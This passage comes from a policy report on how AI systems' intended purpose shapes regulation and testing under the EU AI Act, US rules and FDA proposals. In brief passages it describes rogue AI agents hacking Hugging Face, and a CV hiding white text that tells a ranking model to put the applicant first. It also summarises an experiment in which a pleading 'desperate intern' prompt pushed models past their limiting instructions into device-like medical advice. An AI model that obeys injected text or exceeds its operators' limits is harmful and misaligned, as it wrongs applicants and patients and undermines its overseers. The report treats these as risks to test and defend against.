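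The draft's rule on linked components, described earlier, addresses agents made of several parts. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons considers it particularly helpful as agents become more common. But the rule depends on someone having intended a high-risk purpose, and nobody intended one for the manager's agent.

Paragraph 90, as written, goes further. It denies the filter to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a high-risk purpose. On a literal reading, a tool that sorts school applications by grade could lose its exemption because an agent calls it. The Commission probably doesn't intend this, since it lets separable components keep their exemption. BSA complains that the draft treats the developer of a component as the developer of the whole high-risk system. The draft neither states this nor rules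 it out, and the final version should rule it out.

For agents, permissions are likely to be a better guide than descriptions. An agent that can't open the applicant database can't choose among applicants, whatever the manager asks. If an agent has a built-in connection to recruitment software, it is hard to describe as unsuitable for recruitment, particularly once the technical documentation lists that connection. A vendor could also make the agent stop and ask before it selects people. In the example, it would report that there are more applicants than slots and let the manager choose.

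Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the EU's AI Act Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed AI agents on 16 November as one possible topic for its future work.

### Tiers based on capability

Regulators can also regulate a model according to its capabilities rather than its declared purpose. The AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having *systemic risk* if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models below that level.

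A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take

6 × (100 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,

which is just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would take 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and be over. The two models might rank job applicants about equally well, so the threshold is only a rough proxy for capability and a very poor one for the risk to applicants.

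Developers of models in this tier must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An accompanying voluntary code of practice concentrates on dangers such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the code, a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. These roles are all within one company, so the question of whether the vendor or the customer is responsible does not arise.

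This approach catches harm that a provider would not declare as an intended purpose and that a review of its marketing would not find. For example, the EU's technology chief has referred to a hack of Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where the EU was affected and what they changed in response.

But the capability tier mostly misses the harms in Annex III. Version C could run on a small model and still reject people unfairly. A very large model would carry the systemic-risk duties even if it only wrote birthday poems. The tier also still requires trust in the developer. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and evaluation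 results. Those claims are at least easier to verify than an intention, if someone outside the company has access.

### Tiers based on effect

US rules for federal agencies instead classify AI uses by how the output affects people. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out these rules in Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. An AI use is "high-impact" if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on people's access to employment, housing and credit. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

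A general chatbot's risk tier depends on each use, whatever the vendor's website advertises. If a federal office selects applicants mainly on the chatbot's ranking, that use is high-impact. The same office can translate letters with the same chatbot without triggering the duties for high-impact uses.

The weak point is the term "principal basis", because a manager who reads the chatbot's summary, skims the CV and talks to a colleague could claim that the summary was only one factor among several. Version B might escape on that ground even if its summaries regularly changed who got an interview. The agency also has to know about the use, which it won't if an employee pastes CVs into a chatbot without telling anyone. And the memorandum doesn't cover private employers, who do most of the hiring.

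Colorado's legislature tried to cover general-purpose systems in its 2024 AI law, which defined a system as high-risk if, when deployed, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one, in areas such as employment, lending and housing. A factor was substantial if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, which is a lower bar than being the principal basis for the decision. The law exempted chatbots that provided information under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, but even with such a policy, a chatbot lost the exemption once it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

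The 2024 version never took effect. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to apply from January 2027. The new law's scope still depends on a system's effect, since it covers automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision. It relies more on notices, explanations of adverse outcomes and human review, and drops the earlier version's broader risk-management programmes.

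The approaches differ most clearly on cases where purpose, capability and effect come apart:

| Case | Declared purpose | Capability | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version C on a small model, with employers following its ranking | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Version C, but every customer has switched the ranking off | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Chatbot that properly excludes hiring, used to shortlist anyway | Catches the customer, not the vendor | Misses the harm to applicants | Catches the use, if anyone reports it |
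| Advanced model whose agent breaks into another company's systems | Misses it | Catches it | Mostly misses it, because nobody planned the use |

Purpose and effect are less distinct than they appear in the table. DLA Piper reads the draft's employment section as testing a system's impact on individuals where it is used, more than its stated purpose. This overstates the change, because a provider still has to classify the system before anyone uses it. But the EU provider must also predict an effect when classifying a tool, namely whether it will materially influence a decision.

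Effect-based rules also require predictions if testing is to come before harm. An agency can't observe the effects of a chatbot it hasn't deployed, so it has to predict how staff will use it and test for that. M-25-21 accordingly requires the impact assessment for a high-impact use to state the AI's intended purpose and expected benefit. The agency writes this statement for one use in one office, which is far easier than writing one for all of a chatbot's possible customers.

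## How to turn the declared purpose into a test plan

A good statement of intended purpose contains most of a test plan. Each element settles part of the *test scope*, meaning the tasks, people, conditions, measures and misuse cases that an evaluation covers. For the rewritten version B, which turns a CV into a short text listing every job, qualification and language, the plan might look like this:

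| Element of the statement | What it settles | Test for version B |
|---|---|---|
| Function, inputs and outputs | The task, and what counts as an error | Compare each text with its CV and count missing, wrong and invented entries |
| Users | Who takes part | Trained recruiters, not the developers' colleagues |
| People affected | The sample of cases | CVs from applicants for advertised office jobs, including career breaks and foreign degrees |
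| Setting and conditions of use | The test conditions | Typed CVs of up to six pages in English and German, at normal working speed |
| The output's role in a decision | The measure and the threshold | Share of texts that contain every job |
| Human oversight | A test of the person and the system together | Recruiters work with texts that contain planted errors |
| Exclusions | The misuse cases | Sorting applicants by the text, or pasting forty texts into a chatbot |

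The output's role deserves the most thought because it determines which errors matter. Recruiters use version B's text to navigate a CV, so leaving out a job is worse than wording a sentence clumsily. For version C, the measure could be how often it ranks suitable people too low to get an interview, reported separately for different groups.

The company also has to choose a threshold. Suppose it decides that more than 99% of version B's texts must contain every job. If the true rate were only 99%, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* texts would be 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops below 5% at *n* = 299. So 299 texts without a failure support the claim with 95% confidence. If the company wants to allow one failure, it needs 473 texts. It has to choose between these plans before testing, because testing until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

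The sample also has to match the declared use. If only 30 of the 299 CVs were in German, the failure rate in German could still be almost 10% even if the system handled all 30 correctly. The company should test 299 CVs in each language, or publish separate figures and state that the evidence for German is weaker.

### What Articles 9 and 15 require

If version B is exempt from the high-risk tier, these parts of the AI Act don't require this testing. Version C will need it once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027. Under the risk management rules on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must test a high-risk system before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The tests should help the provider choose measures that reduce risk, and ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and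 meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

Article 9 also affects the choice of participants and cases. A provider must consider what knowledge, experience and training to expect of the deployer, the context in which people will probably use the system, and whether it is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A tool that ranks applicants for apprenticeships would therefore need teenagers' CVs in its sample, unlike one for senior accountants.

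The duty to test for misuse is less direct. The provider has to estimate and evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the provision on consistent performance mentions only the intended purpose. Estimating a risk without testing would be hard to defend if somebody could try out the misuse in ten minutes, though a provider might argue that the Act allows it. The Act limits this work to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving customers adequate technical information.

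The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds robustness and cybersecurity, as well as the accuracy figures that go in the instructions for use. Robustness includes coping with errors that arise when the system interacts with people or other software, so version C's testers might submit the same CV in two layouts and compare the rankings. Cybersecurity includes resisting outsiders who try to change the system's outputs, such as an applicant who hides white text in a CV telling the model to put them first. The test plan should cover this kind of attack even though no statement of intended purpose would mention it.

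Neither article sets a number. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the legal terms with machine-learning research and examines the difficulties of putting them into practice. Harmonised standards are meant to help with this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act before submitting it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows a referenced standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

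The only standard in place so far is EN 18286, on quality management, which became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes it as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. It covers how a company runs its processes, so it doesn't specify how accurate a ranking tool must be.

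The standards that matter more for test plans were still drafts when the standards bodies last reported on them:

- **Risk management (prEN 18228).** Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), held a public enquiry on the draft until 11 November 2026.
- **Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2).** The comment period at ISS, Serbia's standards body, closed in January 2026.
- **Cybersecurity (prEN 18282).** The draft reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

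Even the finished standards may leave providers to set the threshold. According to DIN, the risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the deadlines will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

Outsiders may also find it hard to see how the standards bodies reach their decisions. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about that work in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The European Commission (2026) replied to her inquiry in writing, and the inquiry ended on 25 November without a finding of maladministration.

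### One detector in two settings

Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung cancer in chest X-rays. Its *sensitivity* is 90%, meaning it flags 90% of people who have the disease. Its *specificity* is also 90%, meaning it doesn't flag 90% of people who are free of it. 20% of patients have lung cancer at a hospital clinic for people with suspicious symptoms, compared with 1% in a screening programme for people without symptoms. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any detector.

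| Per 1,000 people | Clinic | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 10 |
| Well | 800 | 990 |
| True alarms (90% of the ill) | 180 | 9 |
| False alarms (10% of the well) | 80 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 180 / 260 = 69% | 9 / 108 = 8% |

The software is the same in both columns. In the clinic, an alarm is a good reason to order a CT scan. In the screening programme, eleven out of twelve alarms are false, so the company would have to show that the cancers found justify the scans, the cost and the worry. A buyer can learn very little from an accuracy claim that omits the setting.

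The setting also determines the size of the test. Suppose the company wants to estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for a proportion *p* and a margin *d* gives

*n* = 1.96<sup>2</sup> × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*<sup>2</sup> = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05<sup>2</sup> ≈ 138.3,

where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Rounded up, that is 139 people, all of whom must be ill, because healthy people provide no information about sensitivity. If the company tests patients as they arrive, it needs about 139 / 0.20 = 695 cases in the clinic and 139 / 0.01 = 13,900 in the screening programme. These are averages, so a careful company would plan for somewhat more.

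The company could save money by collecting 139 X-rays from ill people and 139 from healthy ones, which would be enough to estimate both sensitivity and specificity to within 5 percentage points. But because half the people in this test are ill, about 90% of the alarms would be right, which is not true in either setting. The company would have to recalculate that percentage using the real proportion of ill people.

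For screening, even the recalculated figure would be imprecise. About 6% of alarms would be correct if the true specificity were 85%, and about 15% if it were 95%. A test on 13,900 people as they arrive would include about 13,761 healthy ones, enough to estimate specificity to within half a percentage point. Tumours may also be larger and easier to see in hospital patients than in people without symptoms, so the company can't assume that sensitivity is the same in both settings.

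If the statement covers several groups, each needs its own 139 ill patients. To report sensitivity separately for men and women, the company would need about 1,390 patients in the clinic or 27,800 people in the screening programme, assuming equal numbers of men and women are ill.

### Testing the person and the system together

When a statement of intended use relies on human oversight, testing the software alone leaves part of the company's claim untested. For version B, the company could remove one job from each of 50 texts, mix them with correct ones, and count how many of the gaps recruiters notice during normal work. If the tool drops a job from 1% of texts and recruiters notice half the gaps, one text in 200 will have a missing job that the recruiter doesn't notice. A second group of recruiters should work from the CVs alone for comparison, since recruiters who skim may miss jobs even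 without the tool.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues, 2025), a randomised study of medical chatbots, shows how far the two kinds of result can differ. The researchers gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do next, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

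When given the scenarios directly, the models on average identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

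The three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions, so the size of the gap may have changed. The participants were also acting out scenarios and weren't ill. But if a company had intended such a chatbot to help the public identify illnesses and had tested only the model, it would have reported a score of about 95% for a product that gave its users no measurable advantage.

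### How far to test beyond the declared purpose

The evaluator can start with the exclusions, because companies tend to exclude uses they expect somebody to try. For each one, the evaluator can check whether the product allows it and what goes wrong if it does. With version B, the evaluator could paste forty texts into a popular chatbot, ask for the best five applicants, and compare the result with what experienced recruiters choose from the full CVs. Version B's texts don't describe what anyone did in each job, so the chatbot might favour people with well-known employers. If so, the company could label every text as incomplete, make bulk copying harder, and run the test again.

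Misuse tests can often be small, because a few attempts may be enough to find out whether something can happen. Estimating how often it happens requires a larger sample, so it makes sense to save those for misuse that is both likely and harmful.

Neighbouring tasks are uses just outside the statement, which customers may drift into without noticing. The evaluator should check that version B rejects a Polish CV and a seven-page one, but accepts an English CV full of Polish job titles. But the software probably can't detect whether an applicant wants an office job or a warehouse job, so the company should also measure accuracy on warehouse workers' CVs, even though the statement doesn't cover them.

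Dangerous capabilities can't be inferred from the declared purpose. For example, the model behind a CV tool might be able to help someone write malware. The model's developer is usually better placed to test for this, and the EU requires developers of the most capable models to do so. The company selling version B should concentrate on what it has changed. It could check whether its own training has weakened the model's refusals, and whether someone can get general answers by uploading a question in place of a CV.

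How much testing beyond the declared purpose is worthwhile depends on which of the model's abilities people can use through the product and how bad the result could be. A tool that fills in a fixed list of fields gives access to very little of the model's ability. An office agent that can read files, run code and send emails exposes much more, and a company can't reasonably skip testing those abilities because it markets the agent only for scheduling.

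### When a narrow declaration buys a narrow test

A provider can also gain from a narrow declaration. If the company declares its lung-cancer detector for hospital clinics only, it needs 695 cases instead of 13,900, and can report that 69% of alarms are right instead of 8%. If it then sells mostly to screening centres, those results, though correct for hospital clinics, don't apply to most of its customers.

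A narrow purpose can still be honest if the product enforces it, as the insulin app UpDoc does. Version B rejects Polish CVs, so its maker has little reason to measure how accurate the Polish texts would be. A limit that exists only in the manual is a problem. If the detector accepts any chest X-ray and the company sells it to anyone, an evaluator should treat screening as a foreseeable use. The evaluator can at least calculate the 8%, which requires no new patients.

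Evaluators can ask whether customers would still buy the product if they used it only as the intended-use statement describes. If most wouldn't, the company has probably written the statement around a test it could pass. Evaluators should also be suspicious when the company drops a group of people from the statement between drafts. Leaving out patients under 40 because the test included too few of them may be prudent, but doctors will then either have no tool for those patients or use one that hasn't been adequately tested on them.

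The AI Act offers some protection against a purpose that is stated too narrowly, since the provider's brochure counts towards the intended purpose and the provider has to consider foreseeable misuse. But the provider also writes the statement of purpose, decides which misuse is foreseeable and chooses the test cases. An evaluator who receives only the statement and the test report can check that they match, but they may match because both are too narrow.

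### FDA's competency assessment

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, FDA also considers a different way to choose tests for medical devices. Regulators have traditionally expected companies to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA thinks the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for that to be practical with generative AI. Similarly, medical boards can't test doctors on every possible patient, so they examine general competence and then supervise practice.

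FDA's version would have two stages, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Both would apply to the finished product as patients or doctors will use it. Testing only the underlying model would not be enough. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that sells this kind of testing, lists ten benchmarking elements in four groups:

- **Safety:** recognising emergencies, staying within scope, and admitting uncertainty
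- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, and communication
- **Generalisability:** consistent answers when someone repeats or rephrases a question, and performance across groups of patients
- **Agentic competence:** planning and using tools safely

The intended use and the risk would determine which elements a company tests. Communication matters little for a detector that only raises an alarm, but a great deal for a chatbot that talks to people with chest pain. The element on staying within scope is closest to the boundary tests for version B. It covers deliberate manipulation and conversations that drift off topic, and refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

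Companies would set the scope, scoring rules and acceptance criteria in advance, according to Hall Render. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA is also considering whether independent organisations could help with the benchmarking, maintain the datasets or judge the answers. This would reduce the risk of narrow tests, because the company would no longer choose all the questions. Keeping the datasets private would also make it less likely that a model had seen the answers during training, which is a weakness of public benchmarks.

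To confirm a device clinically, a company could run it on past patients' data, run it alongside live care with its outputs hidden, have trained actors play patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or conduct a prospective study. FDA doesn't expect a prospective study for every device. For open-ended answers, it suggests comparing the device with a clinician panel's consensus or with a median clinician, which would at least provide a threshold.

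Some of these methods would probably have missed the failure that Bean and colleagues found. Tests that use past data or hide the chatbot's outputs involve no user who has to understand the answer. Trained actors may know which symptoms matter and mention all of them, while a real patient might leave some out. A company whose chatbot is meant for the public should therefore test it with ordinary people, even if the FDA would accept a cheaper method.

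Exams work reasonably well for doctors because someone who can answer hard questions about the heart can usually answer easy ones too. A language model may fail an easy question after passing a hard one, so its good score on a sample of topics is weaker evidence about the rest than a doctor's would be.

Specialists in device regulation have raised more practical objections. Lenz observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device companies already do, and that the new names could cause confusion. More importantly, acceptance criteria are supposed to come from a device's design requirements, and FDA doesn't discuss how to write those for a product whose outputs vary. Covington adds that FDA doesn't specify how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring. An American company would therefore have a better list of things to test than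 a European one, but it would still have to decide for itself what level of performance is acceptable.

### Confidential files on foundation models

Many medical devices will run on a *foundation model*, a general-purpose model trained by another company. The device maker may not know what data went into the model or where it tends to fail, which makes it hard to decide what to test. FDA therefore asks whether model developers could voluntarily submit a Foundation Model Device Master File. According to Hall Render, the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results on health benchmarks and across patient groups, its safeguards, and the developer's commitments about updates.

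FDA would keep the file confidential, and a device maker could refer to it with the developer's permission. A lawyer at Morrison Foerster compares this to the files FDA uses for drugs, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the agency what is in the capsule without telling the drug company. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, so the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective for its intended use.

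This would help FDA's reviewers more than the people planning the tests. Suppose the file on the model behind a lung-cancer tool shows that the model often misreads abbreviations in patient notes. FDA could ask whether the tool's maker had tested for that, but the maker might never have seen the file and would then learn about the problem only during review. It would be more useful to give device makers the list of known failures directly and keep only the trade secrets confidential.

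It's also unclear why a model developer would take part. Innolitics points out that FDA itself mentions the "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Developers that want medical customers might submit a file to make those customers' reviews easier. A developer that earns little from medicine would have less reason to give a regulator a list of its model's weaknesses.

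### The argument in "Walking Backward"

Everything so far starts with a declared purpose and derives the tests from it. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) calls this order "forward-walking" and argues that it doesn't work well for language models adapted to medicine. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a company defines the intended purpose, then estimates and reduces the risks, then monitors them.

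The paper's example is a tool that lets a general practitioner upload a chest X-ray and patient notes and ask questions. The company intends it for referring patients aged 40 to 85 who have common symptoms of lung cancer. The paper identifies a difficulty at each stage.

Onitiu and colleagues conclude that a tool's intended purpose can't be a fixed starting point, because doctors' questions shape it. For example, one doctor asks the tool to look for lung cancer, while another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. To answer the second question, the model has to distinguish between several lung diseases, so in practice the tool now serves patients with any of them.

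The second concerns estimating risk. The model may invent symptoms that aren't in the patient's notes, and the company can't easily estimate how often this will happen across all possible questions. If the company judges the risk by severity alone, it may treat every invented symptom as the worst case and conclude that the tool is unusable, or rate them all as minor and accept too many. Further training helps only partly. Human reviewers can penalise obviously false statements, but an invented symptom may be a real symptom of pneumonia, attributed to a patient who doesn't have pneumonia.

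The third difficulty arises after release, when the model may turn out to handle diseases or groups of patients that the company never validated.

Onitiu and colleagues propose that companies complement the existing process by working backward. A company would first explore what the model can do within a type of task, such as answering questions, and which intended purposes follow from that. It would find out which questions the tool can handle and how doctors need to phrase them, document which errors remain after each fix, and plan for errors that no fix will remove.

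A defender of the usual order could reply that the company can largely avoid the first difficulty by replacing the free text box with a single button that checks for signs of lung cancer, much as UpDoc keeps dose calculations away from its language model. The second doctor's question also doesn't change the legal intended purpose, which the company's own materials determine. The question falls outside that purpose, but it is easy to predict, so the company should test it as misuse. But a doctor who can ask only one question may find the tool much less useful, and many companies will want to keep the text box.

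The second difficulty applies to open-ended tools but is much smaller for restricted ones. If the tool performs one task on one kind of record, the company can run it on several hundred records and count the invented symptoms, just as version B's maker can count missing jobs. This gives the company a probability, so it doesn't have to rely on severity alone.

The third seems overstated. A language model can respond to new information within a conversation, but it doesn't normally keep learning from its users unless the company retrains it. Doctors may well discover new uses for an unchanged model, but a company can look for them in its usage records.

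Under this proposal, a company that starts with what its model can do may declare whatever the model scored well on as the intended use, whether or not doctors need it. Onitiu and colleagues partly guard against this by asking in which situations the tool meets an unmet clinical need. They also acknowledge that device makers would need much more information from model developers. They base their argument on a hypothetical product and don't test whether companies that work backward find more hazards.

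A company can combine the two orders. It can explore the model first, use what it learns to write a statement of purpose with realistic limits, and then set the measures and thresholds before running the final tests on new cases. If it reuses the cases from the exploration, the results will partly reflect how well it fitted the purpose to those cases.

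## Why a system's outputs do not reveal its intended use

A test plan is much easier to write when the evaluator knows what the system is for. An evaluator outside the company may have only the system's outputs, perhaps because they can reach the product only through its public website. Those outputs are seldom enough to work out the system's purpose, and collecting more of them doesn't help much.

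### One summary in two firms

Suppose two firms use the rewritten version B, and the same person applies to both. Each firm gets this text:

> 2014–2016: site assistant, Keller Bau. 2019–2023: site manager, Hansen Bau. Diploma in civil engineering, 2014. German, English.

At the first firm, an assistant files the text with the CV, and a recruiter glances at it before the interview. At the second, a recruiter rejects everyone whose text shows more than a year without a job, so this applicant never gets an interview. Nobody could tell from the text how either firm would use it.

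The second firm is breaking version B's terms, which forbid filtering applicants by the text. But another vendor could sell the same software as a quick way to screen out people with career gaps, and it would produce the same texts. The outputs therefore don't show what the vendor offers the tool for or what a customer does with it.

The general argument goes like this:

1. One output can serve several purposes.
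2. The difference between those purposes lies outside the output, in what the provider offers the system for and what people do with the result.
3. The evaluator chose the test inputs, so the outputs partly reflect what the evaluator decided to ask.
4. Outputs that would look the same under two purposes are no evidence for either.

A language model could give doctors the same list of possible diagnoses even when they use it for different purposes. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany described asking language models for such lists. Sometimes they wanted ideas they hadn't thought of, but often they had already formed a view and wanted a second opinion. A less careful doctor might copy the top diagnosis into the notes.

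The choice of inputs can matter just as much. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 language models 19 invented mental health cases, each followed by one of several questions. When asked about procedures for obsessive-compulsive disorder, the models recommended deep brain stimulation, which involves implanting electrodes in the brain, in 95% of responses. When asked simply what they would recommend, they did so in 13%. The patient and caregiver versions of the procedures question mentioned brain stimulation as an example. An evaluator who asked only the procedures question might well conclude that the models were built to promote brain surgery.

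### The argument in numbers

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a firm uses version B's texts to reject people, and a 70% chance that it only files them. To update this estimate, the evaluator multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the evidence is under each purpose:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | rejecting) / P(evidence | filing)

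The odds before are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Chance that the firm rejects people by the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that are equally likely under both purposes | 1 | 0.43 | 30% |
| Texts that are slightly more likely if the firm rejects people | 1.5 | 0.64 | 39% |
| A record showing that the texts feed a rejection step | 50 | 21.4 | 96% |

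These ratios are assumptions, but an example shows where they might come from. Suppose version B had a setting that added lines such as "No job listed for 2017–2018". If 60% of the firms that use the texts to reject people switched it on, and 40% of the firms that only file the texts did too, such a line would give a ratio of 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. The evaluator should then suspect rejection a little more than before, but filing would still be the more likely purpose.

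Running a thousand CVs through the tool would leave the estimate at 39%. The resulting texts all come from the same setting, so they aren't independent evidence, and multiplying by 1.5 for each one would overstate the certainty. The first few show that the setting is on, and the rest only confirm it. Repeated probing can identify a configuration, sometimes very precisely, but some firms with that configuration file the texts while others use them to reject applicants.

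A record of what happens to the texts is far more informative. Suppose the evaluator would find a record of a rejection step at half of the firms that use the texts to reject people, and at 1% of those that only file them, perhaps because somebody set up the step and never used it. The ratio is 0.50 / 0.01 = 50, so a single record is stronger evidence than a thousand texts. Finding no record is weaker evidence, with a ratio of 0.50 / 0.99, or about 0.51, which lowers the estimate only to 18%. Marketing, configuration and usage logs can also help.

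An output can be strong evidence of a system's intended use without proving it. If a tool writes "Rank 31 of 40, do not interview", few people would believe it is meant for filing job applications. But a firm could get the same output by running the tool on old, anonymised applications to check for bias, without rejecting anybody.

### What Weissman and colleagues tested

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025), the experiment on device-like advice mentioned earlier, is useful here because the researchers told the models what they were allowed to do. The rates below come from the preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024). The researchers used the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the results describe older models.

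The researchers told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. They also told it that it could support a health professional but not replace or direct the professional's judgement. Under these instructions, giving a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency, was an example of breaking the rules.

Each model then received three requests in each of five specialties. The first concerned preventive care. The second described an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose). The third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do, which the researchers meant to get round the instructions. They ran each request five times, giving 25 responses per model for each kind of request.

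| Request | GPT-4: device-like responses | Llama 3: device-like responses |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the "desperate intern" | 80% | 36% |

The plea was less effective than describing the emergency. The zeros for preventive care are based on the final text. In four responses, Llama 3 first displayed device-like advice and then replaced it with an apology, so a tester who saved only the final text would have missed the advice.

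With only five scenarios, the exact percentages don't mean much. The preprint also describes all the advice as clinically appropriate, which seems inconsistent with its own table, where Llama 3's suggestions for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose include giving aspirin. A bystander shouldn't give aspirin in any of these emergencies.

These details don't change the main finding that written instructions didn't reliably keep either model within the permitted use. A few clear failures are enough to establish that. But the experiment shows nothing about what OpenAI or Meta intended, because the researchers assigned the role themselves. If a hospital had written the same instructions, the outputs would have gone against the hospital's stated intention. An evaluator who asked only about preventive care would have seen both models follow the instructions every time.

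In January 2026, FDA relaxed its position on single recommendations and urgent decisions, so some of the same answers might no longer count as "device-like" if they came from a tool for professionals.

The audit by Flathers and colleagues covers much newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Unlike the experiment, it included no limiting instructions, so it can't show whether newer models follow such instructions better. But the models readily named specific treatments, and all 41 brought up lisdexamfetamine, the only drug FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder, in at least some responses.

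### Whether medical-looking output should trigger medical rules

Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation at TU Dresden, and several colleagues have argued that chatbots need approval as medical devices. DiMe's *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), the Digital Medicine Society's page for a talk on their paper, includes their statement that once language models enter medical decision-making, "they become medical devices". TU Dresden (2023) quotes Gilbert as concluding that the chatbots of the time lacked bias control, explainability, oversight, validation and transparency. In 2025, Gilbert and other colleagues made a similar case about chatbots that give therapy-like guidance. Some of these chatbots impersonate licensed clinicians, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Virtual companions, real responsibility*.

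There is good reason for this view, because patients act on an answer regardless of the terms of service. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* points out that general-purpose models carry disclaimers against clinical decision-making while the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. If purpose depends only on what a company declares, the company can disclaim medical use and still benefit from millions of medical conversations.

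The models also became less likely to include a disclaimer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked successive models 500 medical questions for *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. The share of answers with a statement that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, although the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Flathers and colleagues found such statements in 11% of responses in 2026, but they asked only about mental health, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

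Disclaimers are poor evidence of a system's intended use. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety, so the same model could look like a cautious chatbot or a clinical tool depending on which topic an evaluator chose. The decline in disclaimers over time doesn't show that chatbots became medical products either, because developers may just have changed how the models respond.

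In July 2025, FDA came close to classifying a product by its output. WHOOP, which makes fitness wristbands, had added a feature that gave wearers a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The company called it a wellness feature and added disclaimers. In its *Warning Letter* (2025), FDA told WHOOP that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, and that the disclaimers didn't change this.

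Besides the output, FDA pointed to the company's statements, a colour-coded gauge that marked a target range, and people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. This fits the US regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), which defines intended use as the *objective intent* of those responsible for a product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can include what they say, how they design the product and how they distribute it.

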